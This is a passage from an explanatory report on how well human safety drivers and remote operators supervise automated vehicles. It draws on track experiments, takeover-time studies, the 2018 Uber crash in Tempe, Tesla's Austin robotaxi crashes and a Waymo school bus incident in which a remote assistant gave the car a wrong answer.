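| Training | Eyes on the road | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
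| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |

The groups are too small to rank the methods of preparing drivers, but holding the wheel showed no sign of helping. Nine of the 30 drivers who got hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, and most of them had their hands on the wheel at the time.

Victor and colleagues' summary describes these drivers as crashing with their eyes on the obstacle, but six of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment glanced away during the last five seconds. All five who crashed in the second experiment looked ahead throughout that time. In the third experiment, trained drivers who kept looking ahead were much less likely to crash, but ten of the 51 still did, compared with six of the nine who glanced away.

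The interviews suggest why. Eleven of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and one remembered thinking that the car "might handle this". Across the last two experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed videos of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed all reported high trust and were generally later to show surprise, take hold of the wheel, steer and brake, and some hit the obstacle without touching the wheel.

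These drivers had very little time to wait and see whether the car would react. The obstacle was about 60 metres away when the car in front swerved. Hard braking from 70 km/h takes roughly 24 metres, assuming a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, so a driver had to start braking within about 1.9 seconds to stop in time. A driver who waited two seconds for the software to respond could no longer stop before the obstacle, but might still have been able to steer around it.

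There are other possible explanations. The drivers reported their trust after the event, and those who had just hit a rubbish bag may have preferred to describe their mistake as misplaced trust. Some also said they had not noticed the obstacle earlier, from the bend, although the videos showed them looking towards it, so they may have looked without seeing it. Victor and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the drivers were paying attention and made the wrong prediction. Their explanation seems better for the final three seconds, when the obstacle was in plain view.

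One earlier failure was not enough to make people wary. Halfway through the second experiment the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Either the drivers did not learn from the drift how the car would handle an obstacle, or those 15 minutes of good driving restored their trust.

The 28% is the share of drivers in this experiment who hit the obstacle, not a crash rate for robotaxis. With 76 drivers, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19% to 39%, and no comparison group drove manually towards the same obstacle. Staff rode in the back seat, and some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, so people might react sooner to a real lorry. Still, the experiment refutes the assumption that a driver who is looking at the road is ready to intervene. Most of the drivers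 avoided the obstacle, and distrust seems to have helped them more than having their hands on the wheel.

### What takeover times measure

Many more experiments have measured how long people take to resume control after an alarm, known as the *takeover time*. It runs from the alarm, or from a critical event on the road if there is no alarm, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take over. In that time, the driver has to perceive the signal, understand it, choose a response and move their hands and feet into position.

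*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The paper also compared conditions within the same experiments to find out what makes people take over faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
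|---|---|
| Alarm with sound, instead of a visual alarm only | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| An alarm, instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| More time available before the driver must act | 1.35 seconds longer |

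The last row shows that takeover time depends on more than ability. People who have more time use more of it, so a slow average may mean that the situation was relaxed. For safety drivers, the effect of practice matters more. Participants who have just experienced one takeover know that another may come. A safety driver who has not seen a serious error for months is closer to a participant facing a first takeover, and is probably even less prepared.

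In the earlier example of a car travelling at 30 mph with a hazard 40 metres ahead, a driver who needs 2.72 seconds starts to act with less than 4 metres left, while hard braking from that speed takes about 11 metres. Zhang and colleagues' average for Level 2 systems is shorter, at 2.14 seconds, which leaves just enough room to stop. But Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could be much longer than the averages and that collisions come from these outliers. They add that the meta-analysis covers how quickly people took over and not how well they drove afterwards, so a driver who grabs the wheel within a second but swerves into the next lane would still count as fast.

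These numbers are weak evidence about silent failures, in which the software makes a mistake without raising an alarm, because only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions with no takeover request. When researchers varied only the alarm within an experiment, people responded more slowly without it. Across all the experiments, the average response time was shorter without a takeover request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), but the experiments differed in other ways. Those with alarms more often tested higher levels of automation, at which drivers tended to have another task and more time to respond.

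Even that comparison understates the difficulty. A driver who hears an alarm knows that something is wrong and that the car will not deal with it. After a silent failure, the driver has to work out both, and many of Victor and colleagues' participants got the second wrong. Average takeover times also omit drivers who never take over, so they can look good even when a quarter of drivers hit the obstacle without touching the controls.

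Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish responses that the system prompts from unprompted ones, and note that most of the evidence on critical situations comes from prompted responses. They also distinguish silent failures, in which the system is not working as intended, from declared limitations, such as an inability to detect objects in the lane. The supervisor gets no alarm in either case.

Researchers can stage silent failures in a simulator, but the boredom that precedes a real one is hard to reproduce. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers recorded how Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot behaved on a winding country road, then programmed a simulated car to cross into the oncoming lane in a bend. They also sent other cars past regularly, partly to help participants stay attentive. This is a sensible way to study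 reactions, but the reaction times come from people who had help staying alert.

Nearly all this research took place in simulators. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, five used a real car.

### Do paid safety drivers do better?

Safety drivers are trained and paid, and they can lose their jobs, so results from volunteers may not apply to them. The strongest evidence of drivers failing to act comes from experiments by Victor and colleagues, which excluded Volvo's test drivers, so the participants lacked the relevant professional experience.

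Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers in China between March and July 2022. The drivers had worked for eight companies between them, each for six months to five and a half years, and supervised Level 3 or Level 4 cars in city traffic. Twenty-four said supervising required much more attention than driving by hand. Few mentioned that their attention declined, even over long periods, and some said their attention increased the longer they drove.

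This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from laboratory studies, and Chu and colleagues suggest several reasons. The drivers took regular breaks and typically drove for no more than an hour at a time. City streets are unpredictable, and a mistake could injure the driver or get him fired. Eight of the 26 drivers said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. The drivers had also passed assessments after weeks or months of training, and one said about half of his group had failed.

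Companies also asked them to assess the road and make decisions in parallel with the car. This may be the most useful difference, because someone who keeps deciding what the car should do next can check at every junction whether it does what they expected.

The state of the technology may explain the drivers' attentiveness as much as their professionalism does. The test cars could not handle every situation, and each software update could change their behaviour. One driver said engineers gave only a rough description of a new version, so he had to concentrate to discover its faults. Such a driver has little reason to become complacent, unlike one whose car goes months without a serious error.

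Twenty-one of the 26 drivers interviewed said that in a risky situation they preferred to take control even if the car's decision might be correct. This attitude should help, because the volunteers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' study had given the car the benefit of the doubt. But some employers want drivers to hold back. One driver said his company asked him to be "less sensitive to takeovers" so that engineers could see what the car would do. A driver at another company had instructions to take over as soon as something felt wrong. Waiting gives engineers better test data but leaves the driver less time to prevent a crash. Drivers said that in emergencies they ignored guidance to hold back, but this helps only if they recognise the emergency in time.

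Trained safety drivers probably watch the road more carefully than private owners when their stints are short, their cars are visibly imperfect and their employers want them to intervene early, but the evidence is thin. Chu and colleagues describe their work as the first empirical evidence of safety drivers' experience, but they relied on interviews and did not record where drivers looked, measure their reaction times or count the errors they missed. They acknowledge that the drivers may have been reluctant to admit to neglecting their duties. Drivers may also not notice when their minds wander. The Tesla safety driver whom Electrek reported asleep on video is a counterexample, though one video cannot show how common this is.

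It is equally hard to say how often safety drivers succeed. The drivers in China described taking over as the most important part of their work, and the cars recorded each takeover for engineers to analyse. A recorded takeover may have prevented a crash, been unnecessary or fallen somewhere in between. The records also leave out errors that the driver missed and that caused no harm. A company would have to search the rest of the driving for missed errors to work out what proportion its drivers catch.

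## What has happened when the person on board was not watching?

The best-documented case of an operator not watching the road is from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, on the night of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's logs and video of the operator. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses them to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact.

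### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system. The only person on board was an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, who sat in the driver's seat. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, at a point with no crosswalk.

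| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg 107 metres away; label "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Label "other"; predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label "bicycle"; same two predictions in turn | Looking down |
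| 1.5 | Label "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label "bicycle", in the car's path; emergency begins, braking suppressed | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed its label for her, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object while she walked across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a history of her positions, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane rather than cross it. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

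By the time the software detected an emergency, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such cases because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. If the car still could not avoid a crash within the braking limits after the pause, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gradually. It was not allowed to brake hard just to soften the impact.

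The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The two companies said that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems working, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so a real car might have done worse. Still, Uber was relying on its operator to brake when the Volvo's standard systems might have done so automatically.

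### What the operator could have seen

Vasquez's five-second look away was one of many. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

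About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Her employer could have watched that takeover and concluded that she was ready to intervene. But the system sounded no alarm about Herzberg until the last fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It took into account that drivers seldom look beyond their own lane in the bend before the crash site. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 74 metres away. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. The average takeover time for Level 2 systems in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis is 2.14 seconds, so a typical driver would have been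 slightly too late.

But the 1.9 seconds seems too short. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact, but a car covers less ground while braking than it does at constant speed. From 44 mph, at the 0.92 g that police thought the car could achieve, stopping would have taken about 21 metres. That would have left 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, before the driver had to brake. Slowing down without stopping might also have been enough, because it would have given Herzberg time to leave the car's path.

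Even an attentive driver would have had to see Herzberg in the dark. She appears on Uber's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video. A police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg when the car was 194 metres from the impact site. The officer's task was easier than the driver's, though, because the officer was driving slowly and looking for a pedestrian.

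It was therefore reasonable for the NTSB to say "likely", but it would not have been reasonable to use a stronger word, because 28% of the drivers who had been reminded to watch the road in Victor and colleagues' track experiments still hit the obstacle.

### What Uber could have noticed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet, and used the change to put more cars on the road. The NTSB criticised the company for removing a second person who could spot a hazard or remind the driver of their duties.

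Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but Vasquez was alone in the car, so no colleague could see what she was doing. She had begun her training as the second crew member and switched to working alone in October 2017, about five months before the crash.

A camera in the car filmed her, but Uber's managers checked such footage infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and kept no record of checks that found nothing. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. They dismissed nine and retrained the others. The true number of violators could have been much higher, because managers did not watch most of the footage.

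Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and never received a reprimand. Uber rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could judge without checking whether she watched the road.

Uber had clearly considered the risk of drivers using their phones. *I'm the Operator*, a WIRED feature about Vasquez reprinted by True Story Award, describes a poster in the company's garage that showed a driver staring at a phone and read, "It Can Wait." Vasquez passed it on the night of the crash. Uber could have used the camera in her car to check whether the poster was working.

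### The finding, the plea and the defence

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It found that three failures by Uber contributed: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing their "automation complacency". It attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". It also cited as factors that Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

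Visual Expert, a site that analyses the crash, objects that this conclusion contradicts evidence the NTSB itself emphasised, namely that people supervising a self-driving car perform worse than people driving a car themselves. The objection has some force, because the NTSB writes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures but names one human's failure to monitor as the probable cause.

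But the NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. These could both be true, because after dozens of uneventful laps she may have come to believe that she could look away safely. One case cannot establish this, though. It would help to compare how often she looked at a phone on those laps and when driving an ordinary car, but investigators did not make that comparison.

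An NTSB finding of probable cause does not assign legal fault, which was a matter for prosecutors. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain why. She also thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

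The case then returned to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The charge carried a minimum of one year in prison, Scripps News reports. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber had long since settled with Herzberg's family.

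According to Gizmodo, Vasquez's lawyers disputed that she had been watching television and said she was only listening to the show while she checked work messages on Slack. She had given the NTSB a different account soon after the crash, saying that her own phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log contradicts her claim that she had been using it.

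The cabin video shows the direction of her gaze but not the phone, so it cannot settle what she was looking at. Because of her plea, the lawyers' version was never tested at trial. If they were right, her employer's messages helped to distract her. That matters for dividing the blame between her and Uber, but looking at those messages would not have helped her see Herzberg.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alarm that came 0.2 seconds before impact. But her job was to watch the road before any alarm, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It is harder to say whether an employer can reasonably expect someone to be ready for those few seconds after months when almost nothing has gone wrong.

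### A Tesla driver asleep

The Tempe investigators had hours of data, but the public learned about a sleeping Tesla safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area from a video that a passenger filmed and posted on Reddit in November 2025.

According to Carscoops, the video shows the man dozing in the driver's seat with his head slumped forward as the car approaches a junction. He wakes when the car's monitoring system sounds a chime. The other details come from the passenger, who said that the driver fell asleep at least three times during the trip, and that he reported the driver through Tesla's app but received no reply. Electrek quotes him as saying that the ride took place just over a week before he posted about it and that he had used the service a few times.

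The chime woke the driver, but only after he had nodded off, and the video does not show how long he had been asleep. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, people whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over, and a car at 25 mph travels 13 metres in that time. If the passenger's account is right, the chime did not keep the driver awake, and he carried on driving after more than one warning.

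The video shows that a safety driver can fall asleep even while being paid and with a stranger in the back seat. It doesn't show how often this happens. Passengers have little reason to post videos of a driver who is watching the road, so even a large collection of clips of sleeping drivers would be a poor guide to the average shift. Passenger videos would also miss some inattention, because a driver whose mind is wandering can look attentive on film.

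### Ride-hailing drivers in their own cars

Passengers may also be the only witnesses when a ride-hailing driver uses Level 2 assistance in his own car. Reuters reported in 2024 that some Uber and Lyft drivers were carrying passengers with Tesla's Full Self-Driving switched on. It described a crash that April in a Las Vegas suburb, in which a Tesla on an Uber trip hit an SUV at a junction while Full Self-Driving was engaged.

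Such a crash confirms that people use the software on paid trips, but it does not by itself prove that the driver was inattentive. A driver who watched the SUV but trusted the car for a second too long could have the same collision. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need a record of the driver's gaze as well as the software's status.

The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation were part of the probable cause of two crashes involving private motorists in Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Drivers working for an app face the same temptation to rely on the system and have more to do, although a passenger who might complain gives them a reason to be careful. These two crashes cannot show which influence is stronger.

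### Fourteen crashes in Austin

Tesla's Austin service had 14 crashes on record by February 2026, about eight months after it opened. DSHR's Blog (2026) reproduces an estimate that the cars had covered around 800,000 miles by mid-January, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. That mileage is extrapolated from Tesla's figure of roughly 700,000 paid miles through November. Fourteen crashes is also a small sample, compatible with a true rate of anything from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000 if crashes happen at random.

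This period is the most useful for judging safety monitors because a monitor with a kill switch was on board for all those miles. Later totals mix monitored and unmonitored cars, so a larger crash count would not necessarily be better evidence about the monitors.

DSHR's Blog estimates that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as a normal driver. The comparison is unfair to Tesla if the figure for normal drivers leaves out minor bumps that Tesla has to report. Even an accurate comparison would measure the software and the monitor together, so it would not show whether the monitor was inattentive, or was attentive but had too little time or no way to prevent the crash.

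Judging by Uber's records, the person on board might be unable to prevent many crashes. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind, where a stop control does not help. Other crashes were due to remote driving, such as the July 2025 collision with a metal fence.

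The crashes would be easier to sort with a description of each. Waymo, Zoox and the other companies in the federal database publish theirs, but Tesla keeps its descriptions confidential, as DSHR's Blog points out.

Even full crash descriptions would leave out the monitors' successes, because there is no crash to report when a monitor stops the car in time. Suppose monitors could have prevented ten of the 14 crashes. The invented figures below show how monitors of very different quality could each fail to prevent ten crashes over 800,000 miles.

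| Dangerous software errors | Miles between errors | Monitor stops the car in time | Crashes | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 8,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 10 | 99% |

The top row has fairly good software and monitors who miss half of its dangerous errors, while the bottom row has very poor software and excellent monitors. The crash count is the same, so the public can't tell from it which row is closest to the truth.

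Passengers' videos show a few errors that did not end in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, contacted Tesla the day after the June 2025 launch because videos showed its cars driving erratically and possibly breaking traffic laws, Fortune (2025) reported. Most of the passengers were investors, analysts and influencers whom Tesla had invited. Their videos are evidence that the software made mistakes with monitors on board, but they don't establish whether the monitors were inattentive. A monitor who let a mistake pass may have missed it, or may have seen it and judged that stopping in traffic would be more dangerous.

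## Can a remote operator understand and help many vehicles at once?

A remote assistant can serve dozens of robotaxis if requests are short, infrequent and spread over the day, but not if many cars get stuck at the same moment. This estimate also doesn't account for whether the assistant's answers are right, which is hard to guarantee because the assistant has to judge a street he or she was not watching a few seconds earlier.

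### One request, step by step

A robotaxi requests help when its software meets something it cannot resolve. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) lists reasons that companies gave California for handing control of test cars back to a human. These reasons include sun glare, construction zones, small debris in the road and heavy rain. A car without a safety driver has to send such problems to a remote operator.

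According to experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), an operator next receives a notification, checks and confirms it, connects to the car and assesses the situation through its cameras. The operator then helps, watches the car carry out the manoeuvre, and disconnects. If every operator is busy, the request joins a queue while the car waits, usually in the road.

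An operator may answer a yes-or-no question with one click, or may need several minutes to guide the car around an obstacle. The software then checks the reply and may reject it. All of these steps take up the operator's time, so a reply that takes two seconds to give may occupy the operator for 30 seconds.

One expert stressed that remote driving is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. An operator who did this would have both jobs described earlier, watching the fleet and answering requests, and each request would interrupt the watching.

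### The school bus in Austin

The best public record of a single request is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for such a bus on an undivided road like this one.

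An empty Waymo car, approaching the bus from the opposite direction in daylight and clear weather, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another driver passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the driver behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

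The software had acted correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo says its software can reject a suggestion, but that did not prevent the mistake. Such a check can catch a reply that contradicts something the software has detected with high confidence, such as an instruction to drive through a wall. But the software sent the question because it had low confidence about whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

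The NTSB has not explained the assistant's mistake. Its preliminary account leaves out how long the assistant looked and how clearly the stop arms appeared on the screen. Four drivers had already ignored the bus before the assistant replied, which may have made the scene look like ordinary traffic. Most such prompts may also concern parked or moving buses, in which case assistants would usually answer "No" and rarely see a bus with active signals.

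Waymo cars have passed stopped school buses on other occasions, though it is unclear what part remote staff played in those cases. Austin's school district had reported several since the start of the school year, and on 10 December, a month before the January incident, Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 cars to update their software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further case on 25 March.

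### Understanding a street through a screen

Researchers call what the assistant lacked *situation awareness*. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies a standard three-level model of it, in which each level depends on the one before. An operator has to perceive what is relevant in the scene, understand what it means for the car's goal, and predict what will happen next. In Austin, that meant seeing the stop arms, realising that they applied to oncoming traffic, and expecting children to cross.

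A driver who has been on the street for a minute already has much of this, while a remote assistant starts with none of it and has only what the cameras and network deliver. The same paper cites an experiment in which people watching a video feed did poorly at identifying objects and at working out where they were. Assistants at Waymo can rewind the footage, which should help with the second problem but takes time.

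To find out what people understand from such footage, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed ten participants eight videos of driving on motorways, rural roads, residential streets and main roads. Whenever a video stopped, participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Their descriptions provide a detailed record of what people notice without being asked specific questions, but ten participants are too few to establish an error rate.

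A remote operator's screen can show too little information or too much. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) reviews two earlier trials in which participants raised these opposite problems. In one, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five incidents. They complained that they lacked information, especially a view all round the vehicle, and could not tell when the automation was ready to take over again. In the other, people worked with six monitors and a touchscreen, and some of their suggestions were about the overwhelming amount of information.

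Touch cues may help operators monitor several vehicles at once. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had people monitor automated ground and air vehicles in hazardous situations. Participants who received touch cues, with or without visual cues, had better situation awareness than those who received only visual cues, and their workload was no higher. However, the study measured situation awareness with a rating questionnaire, and people can feel well informed but still be wrong about details such as whether a school bus has its stop arm out.

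These studies examined what people understood, or felt they understood, but not how long they took to understand it. This gap matters because the number of cars per assistant depends heavily on that time. A company can cut its costs by expecting replies in ten seconds instead of 30, but this research doesn't show how short the time limit can get before the answers get worse.

### Several requests at once

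Colley and colleagues tested what happens when requests for help coincide. Their 23 participants, aged 18 to 28 and new to remote operation, had to guide simulated cars through motorway road works. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. They used three methods: dragging the mouse to draw a path, clicking a series of points, or choosing from paths the software suggested.

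Participants didn't really help four cars at once, because the screen let them control one car and watch a second while any others waited in a list. As the number of requests rose, participants left more of them unresolved and cars stood still for longer, which is unavoidable if one person has more to do in the same two minutes. But the quality of the help fell as well. On a measure that allows for the waiting, cars strayed 17% further from the middle of the lane with two requests than with one, and 34% further with three.

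| Simultaneous requests | Workload (20-point scale) | Straying from mid-lane, per request (one request = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 134 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 125 |

Workload rose most when participants took on a second car. The method mattered just as much, with an average workload of 9.7 when participants drew paths and 6.1 when they chose from suggestions. Choosing also left the fewest cars waiting, partly because it took as few as three inputs to get a car through the road works, compared with ten for drawing. A company can therefore give each person more cars if software suggests what to do, but the person may then approve its suggestions too readily.

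Colley and colleagues made the task easier than real work in some ways. Every request concerned the same kind of road works, the pictures arrived without delay, and the cars avoided collisions by themselves. But a trained assistant should be faster than a student trying the task for the first time. The experiment is good evidence that simultaneous requests make the help worse, but it doesn't reliably show how much worse the help would get at Waymo.

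Switching between cars also causes delays. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that a person who turns to a neglected robot needs time to understand its state, and that the robot's performance may keep falling in the meantime. While a robotaxi operator catches up, traffic might build up behind the car, or a bus might close its doors.

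Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied the kind of fleet monitoring that the expert quoted above would like. Their 24 participants watched video from three, five, seven and nine cars, in varying order, for 15 minutes each. They had to spot cars that were stuck and pass them to a colleague. Each stopped car showed a message explaining why it had stopped, sometimes with a request for assistance.

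Participants intervened in 92% of cases in which the car requested it and did not intervene in 94% of cases in which it made no request. They mostly did what the message indicated, so it is unclear what watching the cars added. An ideal monitor would also catch cars that are stuck but have not requested help, but the 94% figure does not separate those cases from harmless stops at traffic lights. More than half of the unnecessary interventions involved a car waiting for passengers to get in or out. The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, whether or not it needed help.

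Drone operators are a useful comparison because they have done this kind of work for longer. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator can monitor the health and status of up to 15 aircraft but can control no more than three, given a moderate level of automation. The limit depends on whether the operator is monitoring or controlling, so a figure for monitoring status does not justify a staffing level for remote driving.

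None of these experiments can show how tiredness affects remote staff. Colley and colleagues' sessions lasted 80 minutes on average and Bogg and Birrell's trials took an hour in total, whereas an assistant may answer requests for a whole shift. Vigilance research applies only partly, because an assistant who is constantly answering questions is more likely to be overworked than bored.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

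Senator Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about *latency*, the time a message takes to travel between car and office. Their answers, published in March 2026, are the most detailed public figures on it.

| Company | Average delay, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | Not given in the report |
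| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | Not given in the report |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given in the report |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to the car | Not given in the report |
| Zoox | Not given in the report | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Refused | Refused |

Markey's office treats this spread as a sign that each company has set its own safety threshold. Its warning figure of 300 milliseconds comes from a simulator study in which 28 people drove a car remotely and already drove worse at about that delay. The video reaches a remote driver late, and the driver's response then reaches the car late. Motional's two figures add up to 380 milliseconds, in which a car at 10 mph travels 1.7 metres.

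Signal delay matters much less for a remote assistant. If the car is standing still and the assistant needs 20 seconds to study the scene, another tenth of a second for the signal to cross the Pacific makes almost no difference. The report acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Its strongest example of a risk from delay is a car that needs advice during an emergency, but a service that relied on a remote assistant answering within half a second would be unsafe even if the signal arrived instantly.

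Tesla's missing answer therefore matters most. Its staff may drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph, but whether that limit is low enough depends on the delay, and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case figure. A limit at that level has some support. According to Colley and colleagues, Cummings and co-authors concluded that taking over a fast-moving car remotely within seconds would be unsafe, which leaves only cars that have already pulled over or are travelling below 10 mph.

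None of the seven companies disclosed how often their staff step in, but all maintained that their software can drive safely without remote help and would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that even if its staff saw outdated images, the car would not act on guidance "that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The Austin case shows a weakness in that assurance, at least for Waymo, because the assistant's "No" did conflict with reality. Several companies also said that if a car cannot reach its staff in time, it is designed to enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. Markey's office replies that this assumes the car can pull over without help.

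The senator's other main complaint was about licences. Waymo's overseas assistants must hold a driving licence from the country where they work, but not an American one. No other company has such a policy, though Motional has a few American staff who cannot get a licence because of a disability. Markey's office considers a foreign licence no substitute for an American one because traffic rules differ. It also criticises the distance between overseas staff and the vehicles. Waymo argued that network infrastructure matters more than distance, but Markey's office pointed to the company's own latency figures, which are two-thirds higher for overseas staff.

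The remote assistant in the Austin school bus case was in Michigan, so hiring at home would not have prevented that mistake. But one mistake by a domestic employee doesn't show that overseas staff are equally reliable, and school bus rules are the sort of thing a foreign driver might get wrong. One question in the report is whether the assistant had an American licence and an up-to-date picture. To compare the two groups, someone would have to check a sample of their answers against the video, and only Waymo can do that at present.

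### How many cars can one person serve?

Roboticists estimate this with a measure called *fan-out*, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define as:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

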